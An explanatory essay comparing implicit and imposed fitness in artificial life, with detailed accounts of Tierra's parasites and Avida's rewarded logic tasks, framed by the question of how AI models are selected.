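# Implicit and imposed fitness in artificial life, and which one describes the selection of AI models

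## What fitness means when programs copy themselves and when designers score them

Artificial life research studies living processes by building them, usually as computer simulations, and much of it concerns evolution. A researcher fills a simulated world with digital organisms (programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors) or with candidate solutions to a problem, and follows the population over many generations. In Tierra, one of the best-known systems, programs succeeded only by copying themselves. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, by Adami and Brown, presented Avida as a system inspired by Tierra. Avida's self-copying programs also earned rewards for logic tasks. Researchers use the word "fitness" for success in both kinds of system, but its meaning differs between them.

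The difference also matters for AI models. Developers, users and buyers influence which models stay in service and which become the basis for later ones, and writers on AI disagree about whether this resembles the breeding of domestic animals or evolution in the wild. Settling this question requires an account of selection broad enough to cover bacteria, simulated programs and commercial software.

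### Lewontin's three principles

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. The members of a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and this success is heritable, meaning that parents' contribution to future generations correlates with that of their offspring. A population will evolve while all three hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he also offers two formulations of his own. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* contrasts it with Darwin's own summary, which generalised about actual species, and argues that Lewontin's is best read as a conditional statement that any set of things meeting the conditions will evolve.

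Lewontin noted that the principles don't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance could be cultural instead of genetic. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because that strain makes up a growing share of the total. He applied the principles to molecules, cells, populations and species, and his clearest example is chemical. Spiegelman and his colleagues had mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced mutant strands. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over about eight minutes, the mutant multiplied roughly seventeenfold and the original fourfold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled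 every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

The two strands differed in realised fitness, which is the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals, counted after the fact in one environment. This count does not explain why the mutant won. It also does not show whether the population as a whole is thriving, a limitation that Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, point out for every relative measure of fitness. They contrast relative fitness with absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring per individual. A variant can outdo all its rivals while the whole population dwindles towards extinction.

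### When the score comes first

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by imitating evolution. It starts with a random population of genomes, each encoding a possible solution. The designer writes a fitness function that scores every solution, and practitioners ordinarily call this score fitness. The algorithm favours the better solutions when it picks parents, then makes new genomes by recombining those of the parents and altering a small part at random.

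*Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection* (Lichocki, Keller and Floreano, 2012) describes a conflict in terminology between biologists and practitioners of artificial evolution. Biologists usually define fitness as the expected or realised number of offspring, while practitioners define it as how well a genotype performs on a given problem. The paper's example is a genotype that controls a robot in a labyrinth, scored by how long the robot takes to find the exit. In biology the fitness value summarises the offspring, whereas a genetic algorithm scores the genotype first and uses the score to determine how many copies it gets.

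Experimenters must also choose a selection method, the rule for picking parents based on their scores, and they seldom justify their choice. Under proportionate selection, an individual's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Rank selection uses only the individual's position in the ranking. Truncation discards every individual below a cut-off, and tournament selection draws small groups at random and copies the best scorer in each. Lichocki and colleagues argue that the score is fitness in the biologist's sense only under proportionate selection, where twice the score means twice the expected offspring. This distinction matters to biologists who use the simulation to learn about nature, but engineers who only want a good solution can ignore it.

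A year later, the same three researchers worked out the consequences in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution* (Lichocki, Floreano and Keller, 2013). They studied a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a cooperator loses *C* points and its partner gains *B* points, with *B* larger than *C*. The relatedness *r* measures how much more often than chance an individual meets a partner with its own strategy. If *C* = 1, *B* = 4 and *r* = 0.3, the outcome depends on the selection method. Under proportionate selection, cooperation spreads whenever *r* exceeds *C*/*B*, here 0.25, so cooperators take over. Under rank selection, it spreads only if *r* exceeds 1/2, whatever the pay-offs, so defectors take over. In tournaments of five, cooperators can invade a population of defectors if *r* is above 1/5, and defectors can invade cooperators if *r* is below 4/5, so the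 two coexist. Simulations of 1,000 individuals over 1,000 generations agreed well with the formulas, apart from small discrepancies that the researchers attribute to mutation in finite populations. Since the game and the scores are identical in all three cases, the fitness function a designer writes only partly determines how selection acts on the population, and the selection method also matters.

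### Implicit and imposed fitness

Fitness is implicit when there is no score and a variant succeeds only by getting itself copied in its environment. It is imposed when an outside party decides what to reward, whether through a fitness function, a bonus for chosen tasks or direct selection of the survivors. In both cases, a variant's realised fitness can always be measured afterwards by counting its descendants. Only some forms of imposed fitness use a fitness function.

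In 1989 Norman Packard drew a similar distinction between extrinsic adaptation, in which a specified fitness function governs evolution, and intrinsic adaptation, which happens "automatically" through the dynamics of many interacting and evolving subsystems. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, quote these terms and rename them artificial and natural selection, respectively. Extrinsic adaptation is narrower than imposed fitness because it requires a specified function. A person who picks parents by eye has no such function but is still an outside party with a criterion.

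The model in Bedau and Seymour's *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (1995) is a plain example of implicit fitness. Agents live in a two-dimensional world with a resource that the program replenishes periodically, and their survival and reproduction depend on their metabolism and on how well they find the resource. Bedau and Seymour wrote the rules of that world, as somebody must in any simulation, but they did not score the agents. Similarly, a chemist who adds an inhibitor to a mixture of RNA changes the conditions without scoring the molecules.

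The line between implicit and imposed fitness is not always easy to draw. Channon and Damper describe a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman in which individuals moved about a grid and ate food. Each had a number called its strength, which rose with eating and fell with time and reproduction. An individual reproduced when its strength rose above one threshold and died when it fell below a lower one. Food grew in two separate farms with opposite seasons, and a farm yielded less after a period of over-consumption or neglect. Two ways of life appeared. Farmers stayed in one place, while nomads circled the world and passed through each farm in its summer. When the two groups were tested separately, the farmers survived, but the nomads needed the farmers to keep the farms from neglect. Strength could be called a fitness score, since it decided who reproduced, but nobody had awarded points for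 farming or travelling. Channon and Damper attribute both ways of life to the interactions among the individuals, not to the artificial part of the selection. That seems right, and it suggests asking whether the designer rewarded the trait in question, not just whether the program contains a score.

Other systems openly combine imposed and implicit fitness. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a network's accuracy on a classification test determines its fertility, which is an imposed criterion. But the networks also copy themselves, and some copies have errors that make them invalid. A network's expected number of surviving offspring is proportional to its fertility multiplied by the probability that a copy is valid. Suppose one network's fertility is 10% higher than its rival's, but only 80% of its copies are valid, compared with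 90% of the rival's. Its relative number of surviving offspring is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, compared with 0.9 for the rival. The better classifier leaves fewer surviving offspring because it copies itself less reliably, which the classification test doesn't measure.

### The arithmetic of two competing types

Let a population consist of two asexual types, A and B, with fitnesses *w*(A) and *w*(B). In the standard model, which Smith and colleagues set out, a type's expected share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's mean fitness *m*:

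next share of A = share of A × *w*(A) / *m*

next share of B = share of B × *w*(B) / *m*

Dividing the first line by the second removes the mean. What remains is a rule about the odds of A against B, that is, the share of A divided by the share of B:

next odds = present odds × *w*(A) / *w*(B)

Each generation multiplies A's odds by the ratio of the two fitnesses. If A starts at 1% of the population, its odds are 1 to 99, and a 5% advantage makes the ratio 1.05. A reaches half the population when the odds are even, which happens after *t* generations, when 1.05 to the power *t* equals 99. So *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or 4.595 / 0.0488, which is about 94 generations. A's share grows slowly at first, reaching only 9% after 47 generations. With a 1% advantage, A takes about 462 generations to reach half the population.

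Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend measuring relative fitness this way, as the change in the logarithm of the odds over time. The result equals the selection coefficient of population genetics, which is 0.0488 per generation in the example. They also warn that the same set of mutants can rank differently when fitness is measured per generation rather than per cycle of laboratory growth.

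The rule holds in both regimes, but the ratio comes from different sources. For bacteria in broth, it comes from their division times. In a genetic algorithm with proportionate selection, it comes from the scores. Scores of 105 and 100 give exactly the ratio in the example, so A again needs 94 generations. If the scores stay the same but the algorithm uses truncation, with the top half of 1,000 individuals as equally likely parents, all ten individuals of type A become parents, along with 490 of type B chosen at random. A's share doubles from 1% to 2% in one generation, keeps doubling, and passes one half in the sixth. The score difference is still 5%, but under truncation it is a poor guide to the difference in copies.

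All this concerns expected shares, but chance matters a great deal while a variant is rare. Haldane showed, and Smith and colleagues restate, that a single new mutant with a small advantage *s* escapes extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. A mutant with a 5% advantage therefore disappears about nine times in ten, before its advantage has much effect.

### Selection and training

Selection changes a population by changing how many copies of each variant it contains, without altering any individual. Reinforcement learning instead alters a single model, with no competitors or offspring involved. The model acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely.

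AI development uses both training and selection. A developer may train several candidate versions by reward and then select one as the basis for the next model. These are different processes even if the same test supplies the score for both. The overlap is fairly common in research. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, for example, concerns a single scoring rule in both neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks, and reinforcement learning. The paper sets aside kin selection, the evolution of help among relatives, as hard to transfer to reinforcement learning, as one would expect if an agent in training has no relatives.

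The two processes also influence each other, and *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) treats their interaction as one of the subjects that genetic algorithms help to study. The link is unusually direct for AI models because copying a trained model's parameters also copies whatever training put into them, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit what it has learned through its genes. Lewontin's principles leave the mechanism of inheritance open, so abilities acquired in training count as heritable variation once someone chooses among trained models and builds on the one chosen.

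### Who copies, who sets the criterion, and what the selector can see

A selector is the person, organisation, rule or environment that determines which variants leave copies. Three questions help compare selectors as different as a simulated world and a software company.

Who does the copying and who sets the criterion for fitness are separate questions. Bedau and Seymour's agents reproduce by themselves, while a genetic algorithm duplicates inert genomes. Fitness can be imposed even on organisms that reproduce by themselves, since a breeder may decide which dogs mate. It can also be implicit when something else does the copying. In Spiegelman's mixture, an enzyme copied the RNA, and no one scored the strands.

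Imposed fitness can measure either the trait the designer wants or only a proxy for it. If the designer of the labyrinth robot wants speed in that labyrinth, the clock measures the trait. If the aim is a robot that can find its way out of any labyrinth, the clock measures a proxy, and a robot with one memorised route may score as well as a robot that can navigate. This gap does not arise under implicit fitness, because there is no intended trait. Under imposed fitness it can be hard to close. Channon and Damper describe how Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried in 1996 to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools. The attempt failed, and the three experimenters attributed this to the difficulty of writing an evaluation function that captures schooling. They could recognise a school of fish when they saw one, but the algorithm could select only on the score it was given. They concluded that writing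 such a function can be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand.

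## Tierra, where programs were selected only for copying themselves

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra without an evaluation function. In the system, which he first described in 1991, digital organisms share a computer's memory and compete for space and processor time. Each run began with one program, which Ray had written, that could only copy itself. Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that parasites evolved from this program, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. He also claimed that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

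### Memory, processor time and death

Tierra is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, held about 60,000 machine instructions in most of his experiments. He used a simulated machine partly for safety, since self-copying programs that evolved in the code of real computers might be hard to eradicate. Also, almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number.

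Without numbers, a program cannot jump to a numbered address in memory. It uses templates instead, which are short patterns made from two instructions, 0 and 1, that do nothing when executed. If a jump instruction is followed by the pattern 0 0 0 1, the system searches in both directions for the nearest 1 1 1 0 and continues from there. If it finds no match within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and counts as an error. Ray took the idea from molecular biology, where proteins find each other by the fit of their surfaces rather than by coordinates.

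Each program owns a block of memory that no other program can write to, but any program can read or execute the instructions there. To reproduce, a program obtains a second block, copies its instructions there and divides. The offspring gets its own simulated processor.

A routine called the slicer gives each program a turn. The number of instructions a program executes per turn can depend on its size raised to a power set by the experimenter. If the power is zero, all programs get equal turns, which favours small ones because they have less to copy. If it is one, a program twice as long gets twice the time, a setting Ray called size-neutral. Powers above one favour large programs.

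Another routine, the reaper, starts killing programs when memory is about 80% full. New programs join the bottom of a queue and the reaper removes the program at the top, so the risk of death generally rises with age. A program that makes an error moves up one place, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. A program can move back down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions.

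Variation comes from copying errors, random bit flips in the soup, and instructions that occasionally misfire, so that a command to add one might add two or nothing. In a typical run, the system flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed.

### Why the parasite wins

Ray's ancestor is 80 instructions long. It finds the templates that mark its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. Then it requests a block of memory that long and calls its copy procedure, a loop that copies one instruction per pass. Finally it divides and starts on the next offspring. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, including the self-measurement, and each later copy takes 813. The soup fills up after about 400,000 instructions, when it holds about 375 programs.

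A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The copy procedure begins with the template 1 1 0 0, and the template 1 1 1 0 marks the end of the program. If a mutation changes the third digit of the first template, the two become identical. The mutant then identifies the start of its copy procedure as the end of the program and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring contains only the first 45 instructions, which include the call to the copy procedure but not the procedure itself. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but if an ancestor is within the search limit, the call finds the ancestor's copy procedure and the offspring uses it to copy itself. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

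The parasite's advantage can be calculated from Ray's listing of the code. The copy loop executes ten instructions for each one it copies, and the parasite copies 35 fewer than the ancestor, so it saves 350 executed instructions per offspring. The ancestor executes 813 instructions for each copy after the first. If the rest of the routine takes equally long, the parasite executes 813 − 350 = 463. If both get equal turns, the parasite makes seven copies in the time the ancestor needs for four.

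This advantage disappears under the size-neutral setting. If the ancestor executes 80 instructions per turn and the parasite 45, the ancestor needs 813 / 80 = 10.2 turns per copy and the parasite needs 463 / 45 = 10.3. The parasite's success therefore depends on both its shorter genome and how Ray allotted processor time. Ray attributed the parasite's advantage to an environment that favoured small programs.

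The parasite also depends on the supply of hosts. It doesn't harm them directly, but its offspring compete with theirs for memory. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy procedure, so their calls fail and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

### Resistance, hyperparasites and cheats

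In some runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated the soup for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. Ray tested this by placing one 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction programs. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In the same test with the ancestor, both types persisted indefinitely. Some parasites of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. The one Ray tested descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others of unknown origin. Fourteen other genotypes of the same length failed to invade, so the extra length alone does not explain its success.

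Other hosts exploited the parasites. Ray's example of such a hyperparasite is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them, but two changes allow it to exploit parasites. An ordinary copy procedure returns control to the program that called it, but the hyperparasite's procedure jumps to the hyperparasite's reproduction loop and so keeps control of the parasite's processor. The hyperparasite then measures itself again, which loads its location and length into that processor. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

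Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Programs that could reproduce only in groups then evolved. One of them was 61 instructions long, partly because its templates had shrunk from four instructions to three. To return to its start, it jumped to a template at the end of the program before it in memory, and execution continued from there into its own first instruction. This worked only if the neighbouring program had a similar genome. A cheat of 27 instructions could sit between two such programs, take control of the processor as it passed from one to the other, and have itself copied. The sequence from the first parasites to the cheats took about a billion executed instructions.

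Ray also found that parasites could preserve diversity. He switched off mutation and started a soup with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's. This was a single comparison, but it shows that what a program needs to persist can depend on which other programs are present.

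### How far the programs shrank

When Ray favoured small programs, the genomes shrank considerably. The shortest self-copying program he found had 22 instructions and executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839, a 5.75-fold improvement. In other runs with the same settings, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray let the runs continue. He concluded that these populations had reached local optima, designs that no small change could improve although better ones existed.

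*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) states that Tierra's only selective pressure was for rapid self-replication and that this led to ever shorter genomes. This fits the runs that favoured small programs, but not all of Ray's results. In his size-neutral runs, which also had a much longer search limit, programs stayed at 80 to 90 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over. When the slicer favoured large programs, one run produced genomes longer than 23,000 instructions. Faster copying helps in all these cases, but the experimenter's settings determine whether a short genome copies faster.

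One program exploited the slicer by requesting 72 instructions' worth of memory for each offspring, although its genome had only 36 instructions. In that run, the length of a program's turn equalled the size of its memory block, so the unused half doubled its share of processor time. Ray's rule was supposed to remove any advantage of size, but it used allocated memory as a proxy for genome length. A rule of the simulated world, like a fitness function, can therefore measure something other than what its designer intended, even where no program receives a score.

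The same program had also evolved a more complex copy loop that copied three instructions per pass, so it needed fewer steps to test whether copying was finished and to return to the start. Human programmers call this technique unrolling the loop. The program executed six instructions for each one it copied, compared with the ancestor's ten, even though it needed extra steps to compensate for the doubled memory block.

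### Was natural selection more creative?

Ray was criticizing most evolutionary simulations of his time, which copied inert genomes as genetic algorithms do. He reasoned that if organisms do not copy themselves, the programmer must decide in advance what counts as success. Self-copying programs can discover ways of exploiting each other that the programmer never considered, which Ray described as organisms inventing their own fitness functions.

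In Tierra, the implicit fitness of existing traits changed, though no program wrote a fitness function. While every program used its own copy procedure, a procedure that returned control to its caller had no disadvantage. Once parasites were common, a program whose procedure kept control gained extra processors. Nobody had rewarded theft or cooperation, so their appearance supports Ray's view that interactions among organisms can create new selection pressures.

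Tierra gave programs no score, but Ray's design still influenced which ones reproduced. He chose the slicer's power knowing which sizes it would favour, although no rule stated that small programs should reproduce more. The reaper killed programs sooner if they made errors, which shortened the lives of parasites without hosts. Ray acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible. His web page *Emergence* (1995) describes the original fitness landscape as the efficiency of copying in the context of the slicer and the reaper.

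The comparison with artificial selection is weaker still, because Ray's paper contains no experiment comparing a fitness function with Tierra's rules. Ray also proposed inserting useful code into digital organisms and rewarding them with processor time according to how well it worked, much as Avida later rewarded its organisms for logic tasks. This complicates the argument, because such organisms would have copied themselves and still been selected by a designer's criterion.

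Imposed fitness can also include changing pressures from rivals. Taylor (1999), in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, notes that some of the most spectacular results in artificial evolution came from coevolution, in which one population's success depends on another, though the experimenters still set the rules of competition. Taylor agrees with Ray that a fixed external task limits what can evolve, because all the programs face the same static problem. Tierra makes Ray's claim plausible, but the word "never" goes beyond his evidence.

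### Cosmos and what Tierra did not produce

Taylor's thesis also shows how much the results depend on a system's design. He built a Tierra-like system called Cosmos, in which self-copying programs live on a grid and collect the energy tokens they need to run. In its basic design, programs can exchange messages but can't read each other's code. No parasites evolved in his experiments, as Taylor had expected. He attributed Tierra's parasites to specific features of its design and pointed out that a single mutation of its ancestor program could produce a parasite. The Cosmos result is consistent with his explanation, but the comparison is not controlled, because Cosmos differed from Tierra in many other ways.

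The allocation of processor time also mattered in Cosmos. Its standard setting gave longer programs more time. The ancestor was 348 bits long, but in many runs programs of about 600 to 1,200 bits appeared, collected more energy per turn and spread. After that, useful innovations could no longer spread through the population. Taylor could prevent this by allotting time without regard to program length. In both systems, a rule that looked like a routine detail strongly influenced what evolved.

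Tierra's parasites may also not have been the first, although Fortuna and colleagues call the parasites' behaviour the first evolved ecological interaction in artificial life software. Taylor describes computer experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli began in 1953, in which Barricelli reported parasitism among self-reproducing patterns of numbers.

Ray's larger aim was to reproduce something like the Cambrian explosion, the sudden appearance of diverse multicellular organisms in the fossil record more than 500 million years ago. He conceded that Tierra fell far short of this. Later he and his colleagues tried to evolve programs made of several parallel processes with different jobs. Taylor reports that by 1998 their best result was to keep a hand-written program of this kind from degenerating. It had two processes for reproduction and eight for sensing the environment. Even this required the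 operating system to impose new kinds of mutation and recombination on the organisms.

Taylor suggested several reasons for these limits. A program in Tierra can write new instructions without first collecting material for them, so it gains no building material by killing a neighbour. An animal that eats another gains matter and energy, while a parasite in Tierra gains only the use of another program's code. The designer also fixes the organism's basic structure, including its registers and instruction pointer, so evolution cannot change it. Taylor thought further experiments were needed to find out how much these restrictions matter. In Cosmos, programs had to compete for energy and still produced no multicellular forms, although he had not investigated multicellularity systematically.

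### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Taylor each started with a self-copying program they had written by hand. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such programs with self-replicators that emerge from a system's own dynamics. Its examples include John Koza's discovery of self-copying programs by random search.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Their programming language is an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language, and uses only ten of the 256 possible byte values as instructions. In each round, called an epoch, the system joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and separates the halves again. The instructions can change a byte, copy it to another position or repeat a series of steps, so a string can overwrite itself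 or its partner. The number of strings never changes, and there is no fitness function. When a string copies itself over its partner, the population contains one more copy of it.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. The researchers also ran fresh soups for only 128 epochs to find out whether the initial strings already contained self-copiers. Self-copiers took over in 0.3% of 1,000 such runs, compared with 22% when the researchers planted one working self-copier at the start. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

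Whether self-copying programs arose still depended on the language. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although hand-written ones spread when the researchers planted them. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, but again none arose from random code. The researchers suspect that the length of the shortest self-copier strongly affects its chance of appearing, but is not the only factor.

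A follow-up from an overlapping team at Google revised the explanation of how self-copiers arise. The 2024 experiments detected self-copiers only once they had taken over the soup. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that runs a program repeatedly with random partners and checks whether it reproduces most of its bytes, which let them separate the first appearance of a self-copier from its spread. In the interacting soup, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs tested, on average. When they generated random strings instead, with every byte value equally likely, it took 29 million.

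Random generation needed far fewer strings, only 450,000, when the researchers changed the mixture so that instructions made up half of the bytes on average. A further adjustment, which made it easier to align the read and write positions, reduced this to 94,000. The researchers concluded that program interaction is not an unusually powerful way of finding self-copiers. However, the soup did better than the untuned random search, and people who knew the language chose the mixtures for the faster searches.

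A self-copier still needs interaction to spread, because it cannot overwrite a program it never meets. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces of code beyond a set limit. Self-copiers still appeared under these restrictions, but they did not take over the soup. The follow-up therefore weakens the 2024 account of where self-copying programs come from, but not its demonstration that they can take over a population without a fitness function.

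## Avida, where self-copying programs were paid for logic tasks

Ray suggested rewarding digital organisms with processor time for useful work. Chris Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, began doing this in Tierra in 1992. He wanted programs to evolve the ability to solve a chosen problem, such as adding two numbers, without being given a method. According to Ofria and Wilke's chapter *Avida*, he monitored the numbers that each program read and wrote, and gave a program extra processor time if an output was the sum of two inputs. The programs evolved the ability to do some simple tasks, but Adami found Tierra too limited for experiments on evolution. In 1993 he began to develop Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. He later told O'Neill, for *Digital Evolution* (2003), that the possibility of rewarding computations was the most important difference between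 the two systems.

### A separate memory for each organism

Avida places each organism in its own grid cell and gives it a separate memory, instead of the shared memory used in Tierra. Organisms ordinarily cannot read or write each other's genomes, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot form. Experimenters can enable parasites, but in most Avida experiments organisms compete only indirectly, for space and processor time.

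Organisms copy themselves and divide much as they do in Tierra. The software then gives the offspring a processor and a cell, usually next to the parent's, and any organism already in that cell dies. In the default setup, nothing else kills an organism. The experimenter decides whether the offspring replaces a random neighbour or the oldest one. Ofria and Wilke report that evolution is faster when the oldest dies, because random replacement kills about half of all organisms before they produce any offspring.

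Organisms can also read numbers, process them and write out a result. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) describes how the software checks that result. The inputs are random strings of 32 binary digits. Each time an organism writes a string, the software compares it with the results of certain logic functions applied to the organism's recent inputs, without examining how the organism produced it. A match earns a reward if the experimenter has attached one to that function. All 32 digits must be right, and since the inputs are random, an organism that always wrote the same string would almost never succeed.

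### Merit and gestation time

The reward is merit, a number that sets an organism's share of processor time. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Only relative merit matters, because Avida distributes a fixed amount of processor time and any time one organism gains is taken from the others.

A fast processor is of little use to an organism that needs a great many instructions to reproduce. Its gestation time is the number of processor cycles it needs to make one copy of itself, and its expected rate of reproduction is

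fitness = merit / gestation time

The *Avida ED LabBook* for Avida-ED, the classroom version of Avida, calls the two quantities "energy acquisition rate" and "offspring cost". The formula gives an organism's expected fitness. Its realised fitness may be lower, for instance because a neighbour's offspring lands in its cell before it can divide.

Suppose an organism has a merit of 100 and a gestation time of 400 cycles, so its fitness is 100 / 400 = 0.25. A mutant performs a task that doubles its merit, but the extra instructions lengthen gestation to 420 cycles. Its fitness is 200 / 420 = 0.476, about 1.9 times the original. Without the reward for the task, its fitness would be 100 / 420 = 0.238, about 5% below the original. Whether the mutation is slightly harmful or highly beneficial therefore depends on a number in the experimenter's configuration file. With this reward, the task would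 increase fitness even if it added almost 400 cycles to gestation.

Under the standard model, a type with an advantage of 1.9 to 1 grows from 1% to half of the population in about seven generations, compared with 94 for a 5% advantage. It would take longer on Avida's grid, because offspring stay close to their parents and a successful type soon competes mainly with its own relatives.

Avida recalculates an organism's merit only when it divides, so a reward does not speed up its processor until then. Parent and offspring both receive the new value. Ofria and Wilke explain that if bonuses were immediate, newborn organisms would start slowly and might never run long enough to perform a task. Mutants that performed tasks without ever dividing could also take up all the processor time and stop reproduction. Under Avida's rule, such a mutant gains nothing, whereas a genetic algorithm would copy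 the program that performed the tasks best whether or not it could copy itself.

### The experiment on the origin of complex features

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, describes the best-known use of these rewards. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist who had studied evolving bacteria in his laboratory since 1988, wanted to test Darwin's account of organs such as the eye. Darwin argued that complex organs evolve from simpler ones that were already useful, sometimes for a different purpose. Avida records every ancestor, so its histories don't have the gaps that fossils leave.

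The complex feature in the experiment was a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". It compares two binary strings position by position and gives a 1 wherever the digits agree. Of the 26 instructions available to the organisms, only nand is a logic operation. It gives a 0 where both digits are 1, and a 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other logic function by combining nand with instructions that move data. EQU needs at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write was 19 instructions long.

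They rewarded nine functions. A function that needs at least *n* nand operations multiplied merit by 2 to the power *n*:

| Function | The output digit is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Merit is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 (or the reverse) | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 8 |
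| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 (or the reverse) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B agree | 5 | 32 |

An organism could earn each reward only once in its lifetime, but the rewards for different functions were multiplied together, so performing all nine raised merit by a factor of 2^25, or about 33.5 million. Processor time also increased in proportion to genome length, much as in Tierra's size-neutral setting, so a long genome was not a handicap in itself.

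Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of an ancestor, enough to fill the grid. The ancestor was a hand-written program of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. It could not perform any of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of being replaced with a random one. Each offspring also had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one, so copying the ancestor produced an average of 0.225 mutations. A run lasted 100,000 updates, and organisms executed an average of 30 instructions per update. The ancestor had to execute 189 instructions to reproduce, so a run was equivalent to 15,873 of its generations.

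EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations in which all nine functions earned rewards. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. Populations in the second group tried more genotypes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million in the first, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. However, selection did not preserve the simpler functions that arose in the second group, and EQU did not appear without such functions to build on.

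The researchers then set up 36 more environments, covering every way of withdrawing the reward for just one or two of the eight simpler functions, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single function or pair of functions was indispensable. It evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% under the full set of rewards. Lenski and colleagues describe this as only slightly less, and the difference falls short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.076). But with just 50 populations in the comparison group, the test could easily fail to detect a real reduction. The experiment also didn't test the removal of between three and seven rewards, so it doesn't show how many can be removed before EQU stops evolving.

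### Mutations that were harmful at first

Lenski and colleagues used the complete genealogies to trace how each population had arrived at EQU. The first organism to perform EQU was between 51 and 721 steps from the ancestor, counting only generations in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The parents of these 23 organisms already performed at least four of the simpler functions each, with a median of seven, but every simple function was missing from at least one parent.

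The last step always took only one or two mutations, but the resulting function depended on a median of 28 instructions. In the population the paper describes in most detail, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers disabled them one at a time and found that EQU needed 35, of which 22 also served simpler functions. Most of the instructions EQU needed had therefore evolved while they were contributing to other rewarded functions.

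In that same population, the mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and reduced its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but one of them produced the first offspring that performed EQU, whose descendants took over the population. To test whether the harmful mutation had preceded EQU only by coincidence, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. That organism could no longer perform EQU, which showed that the new function depended on the earlier mutation.

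The rewards explain how such a loss could lead to a gain. Losing NAND halved the organism's merit. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied merit by 32, but also destroyed AND, which divided merit by four. Counting only these three changes, the organism's merit was four times what it had been before the two mutations.

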